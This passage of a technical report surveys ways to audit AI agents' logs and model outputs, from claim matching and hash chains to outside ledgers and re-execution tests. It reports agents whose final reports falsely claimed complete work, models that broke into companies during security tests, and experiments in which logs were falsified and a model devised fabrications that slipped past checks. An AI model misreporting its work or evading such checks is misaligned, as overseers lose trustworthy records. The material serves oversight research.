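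These errors tend to make the agent's work look better than it was. In 68% of runs in Smyth and colleagues' tests, agents left unopened at least one file they had been asked to review. In 80% of those runs, the agent either claimed a complete review in its final report or didn't mention the gap. *AgentSWE* (2026), which had coding agents build other agents, found nine final reports that conflicted with the records, and all nine claimed completion. None of the 21 reports that admitted partial completion or failure conflicted with the records. An auditor may therefore be able to give some weight to an admission of failure in a summary, but needs to check a claim of success against the log.

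### Matching has its own error rate

To check a claim, someone has to decide whether anything in the log supports it. In Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich's study, simple rules, such as looking for the same file name, settled 45% of the claims, and a language model decided nearly all the others. To test the model, they coded 99 of its cases by hand without seeing its verdicts:

| | Model: supported | Model: unsupported | Total |
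|---|---|---|---|
| Human: supported | 29 | 7 | 36 |
| Human: unsupported | 37 | 26 | 63 |
| Total | 66 | 33 | 99 |

The model and the human coder agreed on 55 claims. If each had assigned the same number of each verdict at random, they would have agreed on about 45. The model accepted 37 claims that the human rejected, and rejected 7 that the human accepted.

Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich therefore drew no conclusion about how often agents make unsupported claims. Their method gave a figure of 35.3%, which they report only as a description and consider a lower bound, because the model that did the matching was lenient. They kept the finding that messages mention one action in eleven, reasoning that lenient matching can only inflate that share.

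An auditor can follow the same principle by using a biased matcher only for conclusions that its bias works against. This rules out using a lenient matcher to confirm a developer's total, because it accepts false approvals and so favors the developer. The matcher in the table recognizes 41% of unsupported claims and wrongly flags 19% of supported ones, though these rates are rough because the researchers chose the 99 claims partly by the model's verdicts. If 1% of the entries in the approval log were false, a matcher with these rates would catch no false entries in a sample of 299 about 29% of the time, compared with 5% for perfect checking. It would also wrongly flag nearly 60 valid entries.

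Besides setting a pass mark, as in Feng and colleagues' test, an auditor can use a matcher's error rates to correct the flagged share itself. The formula in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) can be written as

true share = (flagged share − false alarm rate) / (detection rate − false alarm rate).

If the matcher flags 20% of the entries, the rates above imply that 2.5% are false. But if the false alarm rate is 18% rather than 19.4%, the estimate rises to 8.6%. A test with only 36 supported claims is too small to distinguish those two rates. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the correction becomes unstable when the detection rate is only a little higher than the false alarm rate, as it is here.

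Yang and colleagues built a better matcher, FaithDetector, by giving GPT-6 Astra a list of the ways in which reports go wrong. It caught 87% of the unfaithful claims and wrongly flagged about 2% of the faithful ones. The same model caught 60% of the unfaithful claims when given only a one-line request. At FaithDetector's rates, an auditor who sampled 299 entries from a log with 1% false entries would detect none of the false ones about 7% of the time, close to the 5% for perfect checking, and people could easily recheck the seven or so false alarms. But these rates come from agents' claims about coding. They exclude claims that the human annotators couldn't resolve, which an auditor can't leave out, and they may not hold for forged approvals.

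Matching one log to another raises the same problem. Hou and colleagues joined an agent's own log to the log of a gateway, a server that passes the agent's requests to language models. The logs shared no identifiers, so they paired records that had nearly the same time, the same model name and the same token counts. They say nobody should rely on the joined records until the rates of false, missed and ambiguous matches have been measured on a labeled sample, which they haven't done. In a test of 60 requests, the agent's log named a Claude model for all 60, but the gateway had sent them to a model from another company, MiniMax, so a rule that required those two names to match would have rejected every correct pair.

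An auditor who wants to use a model as a matcher should therefore first have people label some entries from the same log, and choose the model and its instructions before drawing the sample. Otherwise the developer could argue for whichever matcher gave it the better result.

### Receipts for claims

Matching a claim to log entries is hard partly because it happens after the claim is made, when someone has to search the log for possible support. *Actions with Receipts* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) proposes recording the link when the agent makes the claim.

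Their system logs each step of the agent's work in order, up to and including its answer, and computes a hash of that sequence. For every claim, it creates a receipt that gives the claim's exact position in the answer, the exact source passage that is supposed to support it, and the version of the source. A final hash links the receipts to the logged steps. A verifier can later extract the claim and the passage again, recompute the hashes, and check whether they still match.

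This prevents someone from cheating by attaching a genuine citation from one run to a claim from another, which is possible when the records are separate. The verifier caught 1,275 of 1,280 attempted substitutions of claims, evidence, runs and source versions. The receipts exposed 99% of swapped claims, compared with 18% for a citation and a log kept separately and 23% when those shared a run number. Checking a receipt took about half a millisecond.

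A receipt can be valid even when the evidence doesn't support the claim. In 16 trials, an unsupported claim shared enough words with the passage to pass a simple overlap test, and all 16 were accepted. Hu and colleagues therefore check support separately. In one test, their better method accepted 7% of unsupported claims, compared with 32% for the overlap rule.

They tested receipts mainly on agents that answer questions from documents, not on approval logs or totals. A receipt for "80,000 approved actions" would have to point to the committed log, the counting rule and the program that applied it, rather than to a single passage, so that anyone with access could rerun the count. That seems feasible, and a receipt for a single email could point directly to the record of its approval. The scheme also assumes that the component writing the log records events accurately, because neither a receipt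 nor a commitment can show that a logged approval really happened.

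## How can an auditor tell whether the log is complete and true?

A developer can write a false entry, or leave an action out, before it commits to its log. Cryptographic protection doesn't reveal either, and careful readers often miss both. Comparing the log with a record that somebody else kept works much better, although such a record also has gaps.

### Hash chains and signatures

In a *hash chain*, each log entry includes the hash of the entry before it. Suppose someone changes entry 41,207 of 100,000 from "not approved" to "approved". The entry's hash changes, so it no longer matches the one stored in entry 41,208. To hide the change, they would have to redo all 58,793 later entries.

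A laptop can recompute the hashes in an altered log in seconds, so a hash chain exposes a rewrite only if someone outside the company already holds one of the later original hashes. Digital signatures stop outsiders from forging entries, but a developer that holds the signing key can sign a new version of its own log.

In *Agent Flight Recorder*, Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026) built a recorder for AI agents and measured what each layer of protection adds. They edited and deleted events at ten positions in an artificial log of 10,000 events. A plain hash chain exposed nine of the ten edits and nine of the ten deletions. It missed changes to the final event because no later entry holds that event's hash.

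The recorder also builds a *Merkle tree* from each batch of 100 events. It hashes the events in pairs, then hashes the results in pairs, and so on until one hash remains. The tree exposed changes to the final event too. It also suits sampling, because seven hashes are enough to prove that a sampled event belongs to its batch.

An operator could still keep two versions of the log and show them to different people, since each version is consistent on its own. To prevent this, the recorder publishes a hash of each batch on a public blockchain, where everyone sees the same value. Bindschaedler and colleagues estimate that this would cost $2.30 for 100,000 events on a network built on top of Ethereum, or $6,885 on Ethereum itself. Events recorded since the last published hash can still be rewritten.

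Like a commitment, these methods protect entries only after someone has written them. A false "approved" entry still gets a valid hash, and Bindschaedler and colleagues explicitly say that completeness is not one of their goals.

Numbering events can expose some omissions. *HANSARD* (2026) proposes a design for systems of several agents in which independent witnesses number every event on each channel they watch, such as tool calls or messages between agents. If the log goes from event 5,016 to 5,018, the auditor knows event 5,017 is missing. This doesn't work if the developer assigns the numbers, because it can number only the events it chooses to log. It also doesn't help with channels that no witness watches.

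A hash can also be valid when the observation is incomplete. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* describes a monitoring service that hashed the contents of 3,413 public web addresses. At 74 of them, it stopped reading at its own limit of 8,388,608 bytes. The hashes were correct for the content it read, but that may have been only the first part of each page. The paper recommends that every important record state whether the observation finished, what population it came from and what it excludes.

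### What agents' own logs leave out

An agent's log usually comes from its *harness*, the software that runs tools for the model and passes back the results. In *HEARSAY*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) studied whether someone who wasn't present can check such a log. They began with the source code of sixteen agent frameworks, and in all of them only the harness wrote the records. Thirteen kept no record designed to support an audit. The other three kept a log that the harness adds to but doesn't alter, and one of these included a checksum computed by the harness itself. Language models from two companies read the code, and neither company's models found a framework whose records an outsider could check without trusting the harness. The study excluded products whose code isn't public, such as Claude Code.

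Dai and colleagues then added a hash chain to the log of aider, a coding agent, and made aider falsify that log while it worked. In 14 runs, it left out the model's reply. In another 14, it added a claim the model never made, that the whole test suite had passed. The hash chain verified in all 28 runs.

Logs can also have gaps when nobody has tampered with them. SWE-agent, a widely used research tool, accepts only one tool call at a time. If the model sends several at once, or includes an argument that SWE-agent doesn't accept, SWE-agent rejects the reply and asks for another. It saves neither the reply nor the rejection. Dai and colleagues ran the released version with GPT-5.5 and found that the logs of 19 of 28 runs were missing tool calls. In total, the logs lacked 37 of the 412 calls the model sent.

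SWE-agent had refused nearly all of those 37 calls, so a count of completed actions might still be right, but a count of attempted actions would be 9% too low. That could matter to an auditor who wants to know how often an agent attempts something forbidden. Such gaps were much rarer in logs from the other harnesses. Of 365 unaltered logs from all five harnesses, 33 would mislead a reader, and nearly all of those came from SWE-agent.

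### Readers miss most careful changes

Perhaps an attentive reader could tell from the contents that something is wrong with a log. To test this, Dai and colleagues copied 115 logs and made one change in each copy. They removed an item, rewrote one (for example, turning a failed test into a passed one) or added one that never happened. Three AI models and a panel of people then judged the originals and the copies, without seeing both versions of a log together:

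| Reader | Altered logs called altered | Unaltered logs called altered |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 49% | 5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 49% | 20% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 85% | 42% |
| People (majority of three) | 37% | 10% |

Gemini caught the most changes, but it also wrongly flagged two in five unaltered logs. The researchers had made the changes hard to spot by revising their method until a strong model that saw both versions side by side couldn't reliably pick out the altered one. Clumsier falsifications would presumably be easier to catch.

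Omissions are especially hard to notice. When the researchers asked Claude Sonnet 5 directly whether aider's logs were faithful, it rejected all 14 with the invented test result, which no test output supported. But it rejected only 7 of the 14 with a missing reply, not much above its rate for honest logs (5 of 13). A stronger model might do better, but no reader can detect an omission from the log alone if it leaves no trace there.

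The models also overrated their evidence. They had to label whether each passage they cited rested on anything besides the agent's own words, and the share they labeled as having such support was 18 to 55 percentage points too high. An auditor who uses a model to read logs therefore shouldn't rely on the model's own rating of how well the log supports its conclusions.

### Matching two records in both directions

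Suppose the agent's log and the company's mail gateway each list 1,000 external emails for the same day. The two lists could still differ, because the log could include 20 emails that never reached the gateway and omit 20 others that the gateway lists.

The auditor has to match the lists in both directions to find both kinds of error. The occurrence test checks each log entry against the gateway's records and finds the 20 logged emails with no matching delivery. The completeness test checks each gateway record against the log and finds the 20 deliveries that nobody logged. The auditor must match each gateway record to only one log entry, because otherwise the developer could list a genuine email twice without being caught.

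An unmatched item needs an explanation, but it isn't necessarily false. A rejected attempt or an email sent around midnight can also cause a mismatch. A match shows that the email went out. To check whether the log's "approved" mark is true, the auditor also needs an independent record of approvals.

### An outside ledger for coding agents

Dai and colleagues built a second writer for coding agents and tested it with this kind of matching. Any harness has to call a model and act on a computer, so they recorded events at those two points. A *proxy*, an intermediary between the harness and the model, copied every message they exchanged. Another recorder noted every program started and every file changed. The harness couldn't edit the combined record, which the researchers call the ledger.

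Two automatic checks compare the log with the ledger. One looks for the model's texts, tool calls and tool outputs that are in the ledger but missing from the log, and the other looks for items in the log that are missing from the ledger. Each log format needs a short rule for splitting the log into items, and exemptions for text that the harness legitimately adds.

The checks caught all 28 of aider's falsified logs. For a stricter test, Dai and colleagues fixed every rule and exemption before collecting 84 new logs from three harnesses running GPT-5.5, and then made 66 altered copies. The checks caught 64 of the 66 and raised no false alarms on the 84 unaltered logs. They reported missing items in 15 of the unaltered logs, but SWE-agent had in fact dropped those tool calls. The checks also flagged all 199 unaltered logs that the researchers compared with the ledgers of other runs, which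 shows that the rules weren't too lax to flag anything.

In an earlier test, the checks caught 109 of 115 altered logs in five formats. The false alarm rate is less certain. The checks flagged 37 of the 115 unaltered logs when only the exemptions named beforehand applied, mostly because of a harmless final tool output that the harness never sends back to the model. They flagged one when the researchers added exemptions after seeing the logs. An auditor who meets a new log format should probably expect many false alarms at first.

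Changes to that final output can also go undetected. One of the two missed alterations changed "FAILED" to "PASSED" in a run's last tool output. The harness doesn't send this output to the model, so the proxy never had a copy.

A harness might falsify what the model receives as well as what the log records. In 14 runs, Dai and colleagues made a harness replace any failed test result with a pass before it reached the model or the log. Tests failed in 11 of these runs, and the proxy's copy contained the false pass each time. But the other recorder had stored the test program's exit code, a number that indicates success or failure. The exit codes revealed the tampering in all 11 runs and raised no false alarms in 14 runs without tampering.

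Finally, the researchers gave a model the rules and the ledger, and asked it to insert fabrications that would escape the checks. The checks caught all 65 attempts that used new text but missed all 35 that repeated a genuine passage, because they tested only whether the passage was in the ledger, not how many times it appeared there. The researchers then made a stricter version in which each ledger item could account for only one log item, except for tool outputs that a harness legitimately stores twice. This version caught all 50 attempts in a second round, but it also wrongly flagged 2 of 21 unaltered logs in one format.

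These are strong results, but they come from coding tasks of at most seven minutes and from alterations that the researchers designed. The experiments also didn't involve human approvals. Dai and colleagues set the consumer products in the study to answer every confirmation request automatically.

### Second writers for approved actions

For a log of approved emails and payments, the auditor would have to combine several sources:

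| Second writer | What its records can confirm | What they leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Mail gateway | When an email went out, to whom and with which attachment | Whether anyone approved it, and whether other emails took another route |
| Authorization server | That a signed-in person approved a permission, and what it covered | Whether the agent acted on it, and what the person understood |
| Model provider's stored calls | What the model received and replied | What the tools then did, and what the agent did with another company's model |
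| Service that receives the request | What the agent asked for and what the service returned | Whether anyone approved it, and what the agent did elsewhere |

To check the figure of 80,000 approvals, the auditor needs both the gateway's records, to see which emails exist, and the authorization server's records, to see which of those emails had permission.

*Notarized Agents* (Figuera, 2026) proposes that the services receiving an agent's requests routinely keep a second record of them. In this design, called Sello, every service that handles a request signs a receipt, encrypts it so that only the agent's owner can read the details, and then publishes it in a public log. Neither the agent nor the company that runs it can forge a receipt, because neither holds the service's signing key.

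### The coverage result

Zhao proves a limit on what an auditor can conclude from such records. Suppose a developer claims that a person approved every external email before it was sent. The developer may leave emails out of its own log, while an independent writer accurately records whatever passes through it. Zhao calls a decision rule *sound* if it returns "supported" only when the claim is true and "contradicted" only when the claim is false. The coverage result shows that if a violating action, such as an unapproved email, could always be added to what happened without changing any independent record, no sound rule can ever return "supported" for that claim.

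The proof compares two possible months. In the first, a person approved every email. The second is identical, except that the agent also sent one unapproved email by a route that nobody else records, and the developer left it out of the log. The auditor receives the same files for both months, so any rule must give both the same verdict. "Supported" would be wrong for the second month, so a sound rule can't give that verdict for the first month either.

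Signatures, hash chains and hashes deposited with outsiders don't help, because they would also be the same in both months. Zhao proves a similar result for approvals. If the developer keeps the only record of an approval, the auditor can't tell a month in which a person gave it from one in which nobody did. Under any sound rule, the auditor then can't declare the claim supported, even if the gateway recorded every email.

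Zhao's model assumes that developers omit actions but never invent them. Aider's made-up test result shows that invention is possible too. Dropping the assumption wouldn't help the auditor, because a developer that can also invent entries has more ways to make a bad month look good.

The result applies to claims that must hold for every action. For a total with a tolerance, the same reasoning suggests that the auditor only needs evidence that there are too few unrecorded actions to push the error past the tolerance.

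### Why a larger sample doesn't help

A sample from the log of 100,000 entries cannot include the 5,000 unapproved actions that are missing from it. If an auditor checks 2,990 entries instead of 299 and finds no errors, the upper bound on the share of false entries falls from 1% to about 0.1%, but that bound still covers only logged actions.

Drawing a second sample from the independent record would be better. Suppose all the actions were emails and the gateway recorded all 105,000. A random sample of 299 from the gateway's list would include, on average, about 14 of the emails missing from the log. If all 299 had log entries, the auditor could say with 95% confidence that fewer than 1% of the gateway's emails, or 1,050, were missing from the log. When the two lists share identifiers, a computer can match every email, and the auditor can use sampling only for questions that need a person,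 such as whether an approval was valid.

Sampling from the gateway's list doesn't reveal emails that bypassed it. If the auditor can't rule those out, the conclusion should cover only "emails that passed through the gateway", not "all external emails".

### Who controls the second writer

In Zhao's example, the company's own IT department runs the gateway. That is independent enough to check whether one team's agent followed company policy, but not to audit the company itself, because managers who can order changes to the agent's log can usually order changes to the gateway's records too. An audit of an AI developer needs a second record kept by someone outside the company, such as an email host, a bank or the recipient.

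*Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* grades auditors on this kind of independence. The lowest grade goes to self-review, followed by review by another team with the same bosses, then by a separate organization that the audited company pays. The highest goes to an auditor that someone other than the company appoints and pays. The same scale seems useful for second writers.

The ledger for coding agents also has this weakness, because Dai and colleagues assume that whoever runs it is honest. A dishonest operator could rewrite the ledger to match a false log. As a safeguard, the researchers retrieved the model provider's own copies of all 708 model calls from the 84 runs, and every copy was identical to the ledger's. But when they later added two more harnesses, the provider returned copies of only 72% and 74% of the calls. The safeguard also doesn't work if the developer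 under audit is the model provider, because the same company then holds the log, the ledger and the stored calls.

#### Actions that bypass it

To stop harnesses from bypassing the proxy, Dai and colleagues ran each one in an isolated network with no other way out. No outside connection succeeded in any of the 84 runs. This isolation is easier to arrange for a short coding task than for agents that browse the web, send messages and use dozens of outside services.

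Bindschaedler and colleagues suggest running the gateway on special hardware that can prove to outsiders which program it is running. An auditor could then confirm that the developer hadn't disabled or changed the recording software. They haven't built this, and they note that someone might still steal the hardware's keys or find a channel outside it.

#### Collusion and records that nobody reads

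A service could also help the developer by signing false receipts. To catch this, Figuera relies on actions involving several services. If an action would normally involve three services but only one issued a receipt, the auditor has reason to be suspicious. This check doesn't help with an action that involves a single service.

The operator of the public log could also return only ten receipts when twenty exist, and each of the ten would pass every cryptographic check. Figuera suggests publishing receipts in several independent logs, or having the person who needs them search the entire log. Receipts are filed by access token, so an auditor would also need to know every token the agent used. A developer could hide actions by using an undisclosed token for them.

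Independent records are no use if nobody looks at them. According to BTPM's *Why did OpenAI's and Anthropic's AI models hack other companies?* (2026), Anthropic's models broke into three companies during security tests, the first in April. Neither Anthropic nor the three companies noticed until Anthropic reviewed its own records months later. That review came after news that OpenAI's models had similarly broken into Hugging Face, which had detected the intrusion itself.

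### Privacy and cost

A second writer usually creates a second copy of sensitive data. Zhao recommends keeping only the fields needed to decide the claim, and limiting who can see them and for how long. For approved emails, the recipient, the time, a hash of the attachment and the permission number might be enough. The ledger for coding agents is far more intrusive. It compares full texts, so it stores everything that passes between the harness and the model.

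Encryption can limit what an auditor sees. Bindschaedler and colleagues encrypt each event with its own key, so a developer could open three sampled events out of a thousand and keep the rest private. But the keys for all the events in a batch come from one batch key, and anyone who obtains it, for example through a court order, can read the entire batch.

The computing overhead is small. The ledger has to hold about 1.08 times as much data as the logs it checks, although Dai and colleagues' version took up 2.78 times as much because it kept repeated copies of files. Their proxy delayed each model call by about a millisecond. A service takes about half a millisecond to issue a Sello receipt.

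Persuading other organizations to keep records for somebody else's audit may be much harder. Figuera writes that services have no inherent incentive to issue receipts, and that none had adopted Sello as of 2026.

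## Can outputs and computing use be checked by running the model again?

An auditor may be able to check a language model's response by producing it again, whereas checking an approval requires somebody else's record of it. Suppose a developer logs every prompt and response, and reports that one named model answered all ten million customer requests in a month. The developer could have saved money by sending some of the requests to a smaller model. In *re-execution*, the auditor draws a random sample of log entries, runs the reported model on their prompts, and checks whether that model would have produced the logged responses.

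As in other sampling audits, the developer has to commit to the log before the sample is drawn. Otherwise, it could run the declared model on only the sampled prompts.

Honestly reported responses often don't match the re-run exactly. If they always did, 299 matches would support the usual upper bound of 1% on the share of false entries.

### Why identical prompts give different responses

Some of the variation is deliberate. At each step, a model computes a score, called a *logit*, for every possible next token. The software then picks a token partly at random, and a setting called the temperature controls how random the choice is. An auditor can repeat the random choices if the developer records the *seed*, the number from which the software generates its random values. At temperature zero, the software always picks the token with the highest logit, so the auditor doesn't need a seed.

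Rounding causes the remaining differences between runs. Computers keep a limited number of digits, so the order in which they add numbers can change the result. With three significant digits, 1,000 + 4 rounds to 1,000, and adding another 4 gives 1,000 again. If the computer adds the two 4s first, the total is 1,008, which rounds to 1,010. The graphics processing units (GPUs) that run most models split long sums into parts. The split depends on the type of GPU, the software, and how many other requests the GPUs are handling. The logits therefore vary slightly, and occasionally a different token ranks first. Every later token depends on that one, so the rest of the response can change completely.

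*DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites a test in which the model Qwen-3-235B gave 80 different responses to one prompt run 1,000 times at temperature zero. According to *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026), Yuan and colleagues found that changing the type of GPU, the number of GPUs and the number of requests processed together made a model's accuracy on a mathematics contest vary by up to 9% and the length of its answers by up to 9,000 tokens. Reasoning models diverged on nearly every problem within about 100 tokens. *The Silent Hyperparameter* (2026) identifies the choice of inference engine, the software that serves the model, as a separate source of variation. Lim and Yong found that even with an unchanged setup, only 16 of 20 repeated GPU runs matched the first run token for token.

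Engineers can remove much of this variation. Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company, wrote GPU programs that add numbers in the same order however many requests arrive together. This slows the main calculations by about 20%, and the results still differ between types of GPU. *Vosti* (2026) requires a whole system to produce logits that are identical to the last bit when the model, setup, prompt and sampling state are the same. Its researchers built a system to meet this standard. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) suggests running models with whole-number arithmetic, which doesn't depend on the order of addition.

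With such a system, the auditor could simply test whether two outputs are equal. But Karvonen and colleagues expect auditors will still need statistical comparisons, because providers use many kinds of chips and software.

### Comparing tokens under a shared seed

DiFR stands for "divergence from reference". Its main version, Token-DiFR, measures how far each logged token is from the one the auditor's copy of the model would have generated.

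The developer and the auditor first agree on a specification of the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training), the numerical precision, the sampling settings and the seed. The auditor then runs the model on the prompt and the logged response together, rather than generating a new response. The model computes logits for every position in one pass. At each position it has the same preceding text as the developer's model had, so one unexpected token doesn't affect the comparison at later positions. A GPU can typically check text this way three to five times as fast as it can generate it.

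Next, the auditor repeats the random choice. The software in the study adds random noise to each logit, multiplied by the temperature, and picks the token with the highest result. The same seed gives the same noise, so only rounding can make an honest developer's choice differ from the auditor's. The score for a position is

δ = (ℓ[a] + T·g[a]) − (ℓ[d] + T·g[d]),

where ℓ is a token's logit, g its noise, T the temperature, a the auditor's token and d the token in the developer's log. If the two tokens are the same, the score is zero.

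Suppose that, after adding noise, the auditor gets 5.30 for "large", 5.28 for "big" and 2.30 for "huge". The auditor's token is "large", which has the highest value. If the log has "big", the score is the difference between the two values, 0.02, which rounding could easily explain. If the log has "huge", the score is 3.00, and a different model or setting is more likely. The auditor caps very large scores so that a few rare tokens don't dominate the average.

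Finally, the auditor averages the scores over a batch of tokens and compares the average with a threshold. The auditor sets this threshold using honest runs on trusted hardware. If 1% of honest batches exceed it, the false alarm rate is 1% per batch.

#### Detection rates

Karvonen and colleagues tested the method on three open models, with about a million tokens per setup. Between honest setups, over 98% of tokens matched exactly. The researchers then introduced faults by using the wrong seed, storing the model's weights with 4 bits each instead of 16, storing its working memory of the conversation (the KV cache) with 8 bits instead of 16, or raising the temperature from 1.0 to 1.1.

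The table gives the results for Qwen3-30B-A3B, the hardest of the three models. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect separation from honest batches, counting only thresholds that wrongly flag at most 1% of them:

| Tokens in batch | Wrong seed | 4-bit weights | 8-bit KV cache | Temperature 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.998 | 0.792 | 0.537 | 0.499 |
| 300 | 1.000 | 0.977 | 0.587 | 0.498 |
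| 1,000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.718 | 0.498 |
| 3,000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.930 | 0.498 |
| 10,000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.498 |

Detection of 4-bit weights is near-perfect at 1,000 tokens when false alarms are limited to 1%. The study's headline result, near-perfect detection within 300 tokens, does not apply that limit.

Subtle faults take many tokens to detect because a slightly degraded model usually picks the same token as the original. The test missed the higher temperature in these runs because the honest batches came from two types of GPU, and the differences between them hid the fault. When the auditor used the same type of GPU and the same software as the provider, a few thousand tokens were enough to detect this fault.

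The false alarm rate depends on which setups the auditor accepts as honest. For this model, one widely used software library gave scores about as large as the 8-bit KV cache did, even though it ran the correct model at full precision. Karvonen and colleagues left that library out of the honest group. A provider that used it in good faith would probably face a false alarm rate far above 1%.

The shared seed makes cheating harder. A simpler test, which needs no seed, measures only how probable the logged tokens are under the declared model. The researchers defeated it by running a degraded model at a slightly lower temperature, which brought the average probability back to normal. Token-DiFR still detected the degraded model.

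#### One response or the whole service

An auditor can detect a wrong seed from a single response of a few hundred tokens, and can usually detect 4-bit weights too. To detect an 8-bit KV cache, the auditor has to combine many responses, so the result applies only to the batch as a whole. Averaging also hides rare substitutions. If one response in 100 came from a degraded model, the batch average would rise by only about a hundredth as much as if all of them had.

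An auditor who suspects occasional substitution should therefore score each sampled response separately, and recheck the ones that the test flags.

*Activation-DiFR*, a second version of the method, is much more sensitive. The provider saves a compressed copy of the model's internal values as it generates each response, and the auditor compares that copy with values from the re-run. For the same model, this version detected 4-bit weights from four tokens and the 8-bit KV cache from about 16, so it can test a single short response. However, it shows only that the declared model processed the text, because a provider could write any text it liked, run the model over it and save matching values. Karvonen and colleagues recommend using both versions when the stakes are high.

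#### What the auditor needs

To use Token-DiFR, an auditor needs the model's weights, the prompts and responses, the seeds and the exact sampling procedure. Outsiders can get the weights of open models, but the developer of a closed model would have to give the auditor access. The researchers haven't tested the method with speculative decoding, a common way to speed up generation in which a small model drafts tokens and the large model accepts or rejects them.

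The method was tested on real services in November 2025, using 2,000 prompts sent at temperature zero to five companies that offered the open model Llama 3.1 8B. Groq's scores were close to those of the full-precision model. SiliconFlow's were close to those of an 8-bit version, which is what it advertised. Hyperbolic, Cerebras and DeepInfra diverged more. Cerebras and DeepInfra were using an older prompt format, which probably explains much of the difference. A high score therefore shows that a service departs from the auditor's specification, but it doesn't show that the service is worse.

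Testing at temperature zero requires no cooperation from the provider, but a provider could serve the full model at temperature zero and a cheaper one at other temperatures.

### Auditing a model that stays secret

*IMMACULATE* (Guo, Qu and colleagues, 2026) proposes an audit in which the provider re-runs its own model and proves the result, so the auditor never sees the weights.

The provider first publishes a commitment to the full-precision version of the model. With every response, it also sends a commitment to the logits from which it picked the tokens. It can save space by recording only which tokens had the highest logits, which takes about 1 kilobyte per token in the largest open models.

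The auditor sends prompts while posing as an ordinary customer. As soon as a response arrives, the auditor reveals its identity and demands a proof. The provider must then run the committed full-precision model on the prompt, forcing it to pick the same tokens as in the response, and measure how far the model's logits are from the ones the provider committed to. The proof shows that the provider did this correctly, and the auditor receives only the distances.

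Each distance, from 0 to 1, is the amount of probability that would have to move between tokens to turn one prediction into the other. For the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3, the distance exceeded 0.1 at 0.017% of positions in an honest run at normal precision, 1.7% with an 8-bit version, and 11% with a substituted 8-billion-parameter model. The auditor flags a response if the distance exceeds a set threshold at too many positions.

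#### Three thousand audits

A single response often has too few such positions to expose the provider. Across four open models and three sets of questions, the test flagged between 1.3% and 10.3% of responses from 8-bit versions and between 42% and 99% of responses from substituted models.

Guo and colleagues make up for the low detection rates by running many audits. Suppose a provider cheats on 10% of requests and the test flags 1% of those responses. Each audit then has a 0.1% chance of exposing the provider, and about 3,000 audits give a 95% chance of at least one flag.

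To protect honest providers, Guo and colleagues tolerate up to three flags in 3,000 audits. This cheating provider would get four or more about 35% of the time. If the auditor repeats the 3,000 audits every day for a month, the provider is almost certain to be caught.

The protection for honest providers depends on a false alarm rate below one in 100,000 responses. Guo and colleagues had only thousands of honest responses, and the test flagged none of them, so they estimated the rate by fitting a curve to the rare large distances. By itself, finding no false alarms in 3,000 responses would rule out only rates above about 0.1%. If the true rate were 0.1%, an honest provider would fail the audit about 35% of the time.

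If the estimated rate is right, a flag is strong evidence about one response, but a pass is not. If a provider runs half its requests at 8 bits and the test flags 5% of those, a response that passes still has a 49% chance of having been run at 8 bits. The full set of audits can be used to estimate how often the provider cheats, but not to draw a conclusion about any particular customer's response.

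The audited responses are also answers to the auditor's own prompts, not entries from the developer's log. The statistics are valid only if the provider can't recognize the auditor beforehand. Since each audit reveals the auditor's identity, an auditor would presumably need to keep getting new accounts.

#### Proofs and substitutes for proofs

Guo and colleagues describe a framework that could use a zero-knowledge proof, a mathematical proof that reveals nothing about the weights. Their prototype instead ran the check inside an Intel TDX enclave, a protected area of a processor meant to keep even the computer's owner from interfering, so the auditor has to trust the processor's security. The check took 400 to 900 times as long as generating the response, but a provider would run it for only a tiny share of requests. Recording and committing to the logits slowed ordinary service by 1% or less.

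Zero-knowledge proofs still take far more computation. Karvonen and colleagues cite an estimate of about 18 days to prove a 2,000-token response from a 13-billion-parameter model, plus 23 days to prepare the commitments. Lim and Yong reduce the computation by proving only a random sample of the steps. For one run of Llama-2-70B, they proved five of 163 chunks. Sealing and proving took 21 minutes, but recording the whole computation in a provable form took 13.5 hours.

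IMMACULATE is also meant to catch inflated token counts, including counts of hidden reasoning tokens that customers can't read. The proof must show that the reported count follows from the recorded steps. Guo and colleagues argue mathematically that inflating the count amounts to substituting another model, but they didn't test this argument.

| | Token-DiFR | IMMACULATE |
|---|---|---|
| One response | Can expose large deviations if the response is long enough | A flag is strong evidence, but a pass says little about reduced precision |
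| The service | Shows whether a batch of responses fits the specification on average | Tests whether the provider cheats on 10% or more of requests |
| What the auditor gets | Weights, seeds, sampling procedure, prompts and responses | Commitments and proofs, but no weights |
| Tests so far | Three open models, and five public services at temperature zero | Four open models on the researchers' own machines, with an enclave in place of a mathematical proof |

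### Accounting for computing use

Developers may also have to report how much computing they used. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, note that policymakers sometimes treat the size of a training run as a stand-in for its risk, and discuss how countries could verify a limit on it. Re-running part of the work is one step in *compute accounting*, which compares the declared work with what the chips did or could have done:

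1. The developer declares its jobs, such as training runs and the answering of customer requests, along with the code, data and intermediate results.
2. The auditor re-runs a random sample of the declared work.
3. The auditor adds up the operations (mostly additions and multiplications) that the declared jobs required.
4. The auditor compares this sum with an independent estimate of the total.

If the declared jobs account for nearly all the computing, too little is left for a large secret project, so the developer doesn't have to prove directly that none exists.

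For a training run, the auditor can use *checkpoints*, snapshots of the model that the developer saves during training. The auditor picks pairs of neighboring checkpoints at random. For each pair, the auditor repeats the training from the earlier checkpoint on the declared data and checks whether the result is close to the later one.

Random sampling can easily miss a case where a developer joins the records of two different training runs and presents them as one. Every segment would be genuine except the one containing the join, so an auditor who re-runs 50 of 1,000 segments would have a 5% chance of picking it. Baker and colleagues therefore recommend also checking every segment with a test that takes little compute, such as looking for sudden jumps in the weights.

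A developer with a secret project wants to declare too much work, so that the jobs it reports seem to account for all its computing. It could declare the same job twice, or submit code padded with useless calculations that it never ran. Re-running the job would not reveal either deception, because the output would match perfectly. Baker and colleagues suggest searching for duplicates and examining the code, and they expect the useless calculations to be the harder problem.

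#### Recomputed operations

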